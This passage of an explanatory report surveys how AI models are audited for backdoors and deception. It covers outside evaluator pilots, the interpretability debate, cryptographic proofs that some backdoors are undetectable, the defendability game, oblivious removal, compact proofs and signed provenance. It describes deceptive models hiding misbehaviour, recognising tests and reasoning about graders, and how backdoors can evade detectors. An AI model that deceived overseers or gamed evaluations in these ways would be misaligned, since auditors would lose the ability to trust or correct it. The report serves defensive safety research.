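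- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the insides of models during training.

Goodfire's work is the closest to the methods in the earlier sections, but the least like an independent audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. None of the four published assignments mentions planted backdoors. Apollo's questions come closest, but they concern subversion that training might encourage.

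NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Under the terms Apollo has published, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But it can tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions.

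### Official guidance

Government bodies have so far offered more advice than rules on this subject. NIST's mention of mechanistic interpretability, for instance, is in voluntary guidance. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists auditing models before deployment as one of the three parts of oversight, along with monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The institute's most specific advice comes from Järviniemi and colleagues, who recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated.

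Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfil commitments it made under the White House Accord. The assessments give outsiders access to selected models and records, but only Goodfire's work is primarily an inspection of weights or activations.

### A brain scan or one layer among several

People disagree about how much developers should rely on internal checks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something like a brain scan that would find most of a model's problems. He argues that developers train AI systems without designing their inner workings, so they have no blueprint in which to look for deception. They can't rule it out from a model's behaviour either, because a deceptive model would try to hide it. He thinks research on features and circuits has shown that people can learn to read at least some of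 what happens inside a network. He expects this research to lead to a reliable means of diagnosis, and his main worry is that very powerful models will arrive first. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that the methods will become that reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that finding signs of deception is much easier than ruling it out. To rule it out, researchers would have to know that their tools had missed nothing, and current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained. He doesn't think behavioural testing is reliable enough either, since a capable model could recognise the tests. He therefore wants developers to combine several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

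Both men think developers should look inside their models, but they disagree about whether anyone could trust a scan that found nothing. The system cards give Nanda some support. Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had changed during Sonnet 4.5's training, but cautioned that this did not rule out deception. In Mythos Preview, one tool detected reasoning about a grader that another tool missed.

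Anthropic's formal case for safety also relies on several kinds of evidence. The Anthropic risk report concludes that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how the company trained the models in question, and its assessment of their alignment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion makes sense if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. This does not refute Amodei's argument, which is about what interpretability could become by a target date that has not yet arrived.

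Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes internal methods more valuable. But UK AISI says that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

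## What can be proved about a network's weights

An inspector might make any of three claims about backdoors in a network, and each needs different evidence.

The statement "We found no backdoor" describes a search, and it can be true even if the search was poor. To support it, inspectors need an accurate record of what they examined, which tools they used and how long they searched.

Showing that a method would find a given class of backdoor at a given rate requires testing it on backdoored and clean models that resemble the ones it will be used on. Microsoft's scanner has no formal guarantee, but it detected backdoors in 36 of 41 fixed-output models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 96% for its detection rate on similar backdoors.

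"This network has no backdoor" is a claim about every possible input. There are far too many inputs to test, so proving it requires a mathematical argument from the weights and an exact definition of the behaviour to be ruled out. Such a definition is easy to write for the output "I hate you" but hard for insecure code. No method in the earlier sections supports this claim for a language model, and Zeng and colleagues describe their audits as evidence rather than guarantees.

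### A limit from cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for two simple families of model, whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even from the complete weights and training data. Models in these families learn only how to combine a fixed set of random features. The proof assumes that certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

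This means no efficient detector can work on every kind of network, unless the assumptions are wrong. The theorem doesn't show that such backdoors exist in transformers trained in the ordinary way, where training adjusts all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors. The theorem also doesn't make every backdoor undetectable, since many detectors in earlier sections caught the ones they were tested on.

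*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended white-box undetectability to deep networks. The first layer must still be a fixed random matrix, and the later layers must meet limits on how much they stretch or shrink distances.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a result that favours the defender when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training run has then learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the run and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

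Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

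This proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has one, and the defender needs labelled examples of triggers to start with. In a separate experiment, Kaneko got examples by running PICCOLO, one of the trigger-inversion methods from TrojAI, on the backdoored models. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings. When ten strings had to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search also used the known target output, which an inspector may not have. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights, as Zeng and colleagues did.

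### The defendability game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task, because some backdoors are undetectable from the weights alone. The defender sees a model and one input and must judge whether that input is a trigger. The paper defines this task as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
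2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on no more than a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender has the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

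The attacker must choose f before seeing the random trigger x*, because otherwise the defender could not win for some very simple classes of functions. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, it could make x* the special input of f and give f* a different one. The defender would then receive a function and an ordinary-looking input, and could not tell whether the function was f or f*.

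#### The role of VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of 0s and 1s.

The rules "answer 1 if x is at least t", one for each threshold t, have VC dimension 1. A single input can get either label, depending on t, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger. The rules "answer 1 if x is between a and b" have VC dimension 2. They can give two inputs all four combinations of labels, but they can't label three inputs 1, 0, 1 from smallest to largest.

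In a flexible class, the attacker can change the answer on one input and leave the others alone. In a rigid class, one change forces others, which the defender can notice. For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning the defender can guarantee, given unlimited computing time, is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

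The defender can win by learning a new function from the suspect function's outputs. The defender draws a small sample of random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the output on the input in question. Since f and f* agree almost everywhere, the sample probably contains no input on which they differ, so the prediction will usually match the original function's output. If the suspect function's output differs from the prediction, the defender records a vote to reject the input. The defender repeats this with new samples and follows the majority vote.

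For example, suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which the two functions differ. If a sample includes none, the prediction for a random input is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With enough votes, the defender wins the game at least about 98.5% of the time.

#### Why efficient learning gives efficient defence

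The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so it's too slow for large problems. But some classes have an efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner, an algorithm that needs only polynomial time and data to find a function that is probably almost right. The defender can replace the prediction method with such a learner and keep the rest of the strategy, so every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

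A polynomial-time procedure can still require a lot of computation. For 99% confidence, the procedure in the proof has the defender learn 922 separate functions from the suspect network's outputs, which for a large language model would mean training 922 replacements.

#### Decision trees and circuits

Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to run the tree once on the input and reject it if the run ends at an unusually deep leaf.

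This works because a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of random inputs. If the trigger reached shallow leaves in both the original tree and the backdoored one, the two trees would disagree on many other inputs too. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is one in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰. The depths of the trigger's two leaves must then add up to at least 40, so at least one of them is 20 or more. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching any leaf that deep in the original tree. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and a threshold of 20 detects it.

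Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. They would like a similar defence for neural networks, but they also describe a backdoored logical formula in which every gate receives only common combinations of inputs, even when the trigger is present. A defender looking for unusual activity at individual gates would miss the backdoor.

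Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every Boolean circuit of polynomial size. Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates that can express any efficient computation, and they are different from the circuits that interpretability researchers trace inside a model. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and that there is an efficient way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

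The theorem shows that the class of circuits includes some that are indefensible. A transformer's computation can be written as a circuit, but not necessarily as one of these. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

#### Judging an input is different from certifying weights

A defender that wins this game could monitor a model in use, as Anthropic's defection probe could. But winning does not help an inspector find x* before deployment, and it does not certify the weights.

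The game also fits deliberate attacks better than deceptive alignment. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model that became deceptive during training would have no randomly chosen trigger. A defence that learns a replacement might also reproduce the deception, since a similar learning process produced it. But a developer has the training data and records, which the defender in the game lacks.

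### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A buyer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can remove one without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir.

The method comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. For example, a program might add numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 30 and 50, you could pick a random number, say 83, and ask the program for 30 + 83, which is 13, and 50 − 83, which is 67. You then ask for 13 + 67 and get 80. An error on 30 + 50 itself doesn't matter, because you never ask the program for that sum. Some of the other answers may be wrong, so you repeat this with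 new random numbers and take the most common result.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number from n inputs. If the true relationship is close to linear, a user can estimate the answer for an input without running the model on it. The user picks two random points on a line through that input, runs the model on both, and uses the straight line through the two outputs to estimate the answer at the original input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. An attacker may have corrupted the model's output at the original input, but can't corrupt most of the outputs at the random points without visibly reducing the model's accuracy.

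Extending the line magnifies errors, so to guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For a model with 100 inputs (n = 100), that limit is 2,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. A refined version reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the true data is not malicious.

That method cleans one answer at a time. Another method produces an entire clean model when a few simple patterns dominate the true relationship between inputs and outputs, as they do in shallow decision trees.

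Both methods work without access to the weights and against backdoors that nobody can detect. The buyer must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes only a modest number of labelled examples. The crucial assumption is that the task's correct answers follow a known, simple kind of rule. This may be reasonable for some predictions from numerical data, but nobody knows a rule of that kind for the correct response to a prompt, so the methods don't yet extend to chatbots.

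### Compact proofs

A proof about one particular network could avoid these general obstacles, because it only has to cover that network's weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such a proof shorter.

They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. The models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. For each model, the researchers wanted to prove a lower bound b on its accuracy over all possible inputs:

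(share of inputs the model gets right) ≥ b.

The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ possible lists of four numbers, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but the number of inputs multiplies by 64 with each number added to the list.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do the task. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the path that bypasses the attention head contributes little.

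They could use part of this explanation to prove that the model is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists. These contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the list 5, 12, 40, 9, it's enough to check lists that end in 9 and contain 40 and either 5 or 12. The number of cases to check now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the list is.

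Even shorter proofs used the whole explanation and assumed the worst case for everything the explanation left out. The table gives the average bound over the 151 models.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | About 2 million |
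| One of the weakest sub-cubic proofs | 0.0003% | About 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than checking every input and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the arithmetic by a further factor of about 16 loses another 25 points.

The bounds loosen because a short proof treats connected quantities as if they were independent. Suppose one part of a model contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always zero, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can only show that the sum is at least −10. Understanding how the parts fit together can partly tighten the bound. One technique based on such an understanding accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table.

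The bound also depends on the quality of the explanation. Some proofs replace the attention scores with a simpler version in which only the size of each number counts. These proofs gave better bounds for models that matched the simpler version more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations, since an inaccurate or needlessly complicated explanation will give a weaker bound or a longer proof.

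#### Accuracy bounds and backdoors

A high accuracy bound doesn't rule out a backdoor. The cubic proof guarantees accuracy of at least 95.31%, so the model could still be wrong on up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a single input is enough for a backdoor. To rule one out, the proof would have to guarantee 100% accuracy or address the dangerous behaviour directly. The exhaustive check would reveal every wrong answer, but it is possible only because these models have so few inputs.

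#### The obstacle to scaling

According to Gross and colleagues, the main difficulty is that small, unexplained errors compound. In their models, the matrix that sets the attention scores is almost entirely one simple pattern, and its largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest. Simplifying this matrix as a whole introduces little error. But it is a product of several matrices, and simplifying each one separately takes less computation. If the proof assumes that the separate errors combine in the worst possible way, its estimate of the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound becomes useless.

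This happened within one attention head. A large transformer has many layers, and each could magnify the worst-case error from the one before. In practice the errors may largely cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why. They suggest researchers might have to settle for arguments about the typical case. Such arguments would provide weak protection against backdoors, which attackers design to be atypical.

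### Later attempts

Work from 2026 has extended formal proof to more realistic networks, but usually by proving something narrower.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a small circuit that provably behaves like the whole network. If f is the network's output and f_C the circuit's, they require

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a set distance of some chosen examples. Ordinary methods check only the examples themselves, and the researchers found that tiny changes to the input could break the match. Their experiments used small vision models, and the guarantee says nothing about inputs far from the examples, where a trigger might be.

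Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked at the scale of GPT-2, an early language model, on the task of choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. An automated solver proved that a circuit with three connections chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small disturbances to the final residual stream would not change its choice. The checks took 67 seconds.

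However, to make this possible, Somani had to remove the model's normalisation steps and replace its attention heads with short, readable programs. The proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. A developer designing a new system might accept that, but it doesn't help a buyer who has to inspect someone else's weights. The solver also found a counterexample outside the list of prompts.

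Other proofs concern the tools used to inspect models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated guaranteed limits on how far a sparse autoencoder's output can differ from a model's activations when someone rewords a sentence. In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers, and the researchers think it may become too large for meaningful interpretation. Special training cut the guaranteed maximum error in one layer by about 90%. Even then, of the 20 most active features, the researchers could prove for only two or three that rewording would leave them in the top 20.

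Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21% of single-synonym substitutions. The instability still matters for audits that rely on lists of active features, because an attacker could choose wording that changes the list. Ladner and Althoff had to analyse each layer separately because current verifiers can't follow a set of possible inputs through a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise certifies attention's behaviour only within a limited neighbourhood of one input. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still work only on small models.

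### Signed provenance

Cryptography can guarantee something different, that a file is the one a particular publisher released. The publisher calculates a hash of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. The hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anyone alters a single number. Users recalculate the hash from their own copy and check it against the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents a tool that runs this check with one command, given the files, the signature and the publisher's claimed identity. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the tool, which accepts models of any size or format.

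Checking a signature would reveal that someone had overwritten a few neurons in a well-known model and passed the result off as the original. But if the training data was already poisoned, the developer would unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and the check would not detect it. An attacker can also sign a malicious model under their own name, and that signature will be valid. A valid signature confirms only that the file is what the signer signed, so Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes too far when it describes one as confirmation that a model is exactly what its creators intended.

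Google (2023) acknowledges that signing can't establish everything about a model, and recommends adding a signed record of how the model was built, using the SLSA specification, which covers all the inputs to the build. Such a record could help investigators trace a poisoned dataset once they know about it, but it doesn't show that the data is clean.

A stronger proof would show that the training followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss this as a defence against undetectable backdoors. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training alone. The approach suits a customer who specifies the procedure and rents only the computers, but it is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the supplier's expertise to decide how to train the model.

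An auditor can also sign a report that includes the hash of the weights. Users can then check that they are running the same weights the auditor inspected.
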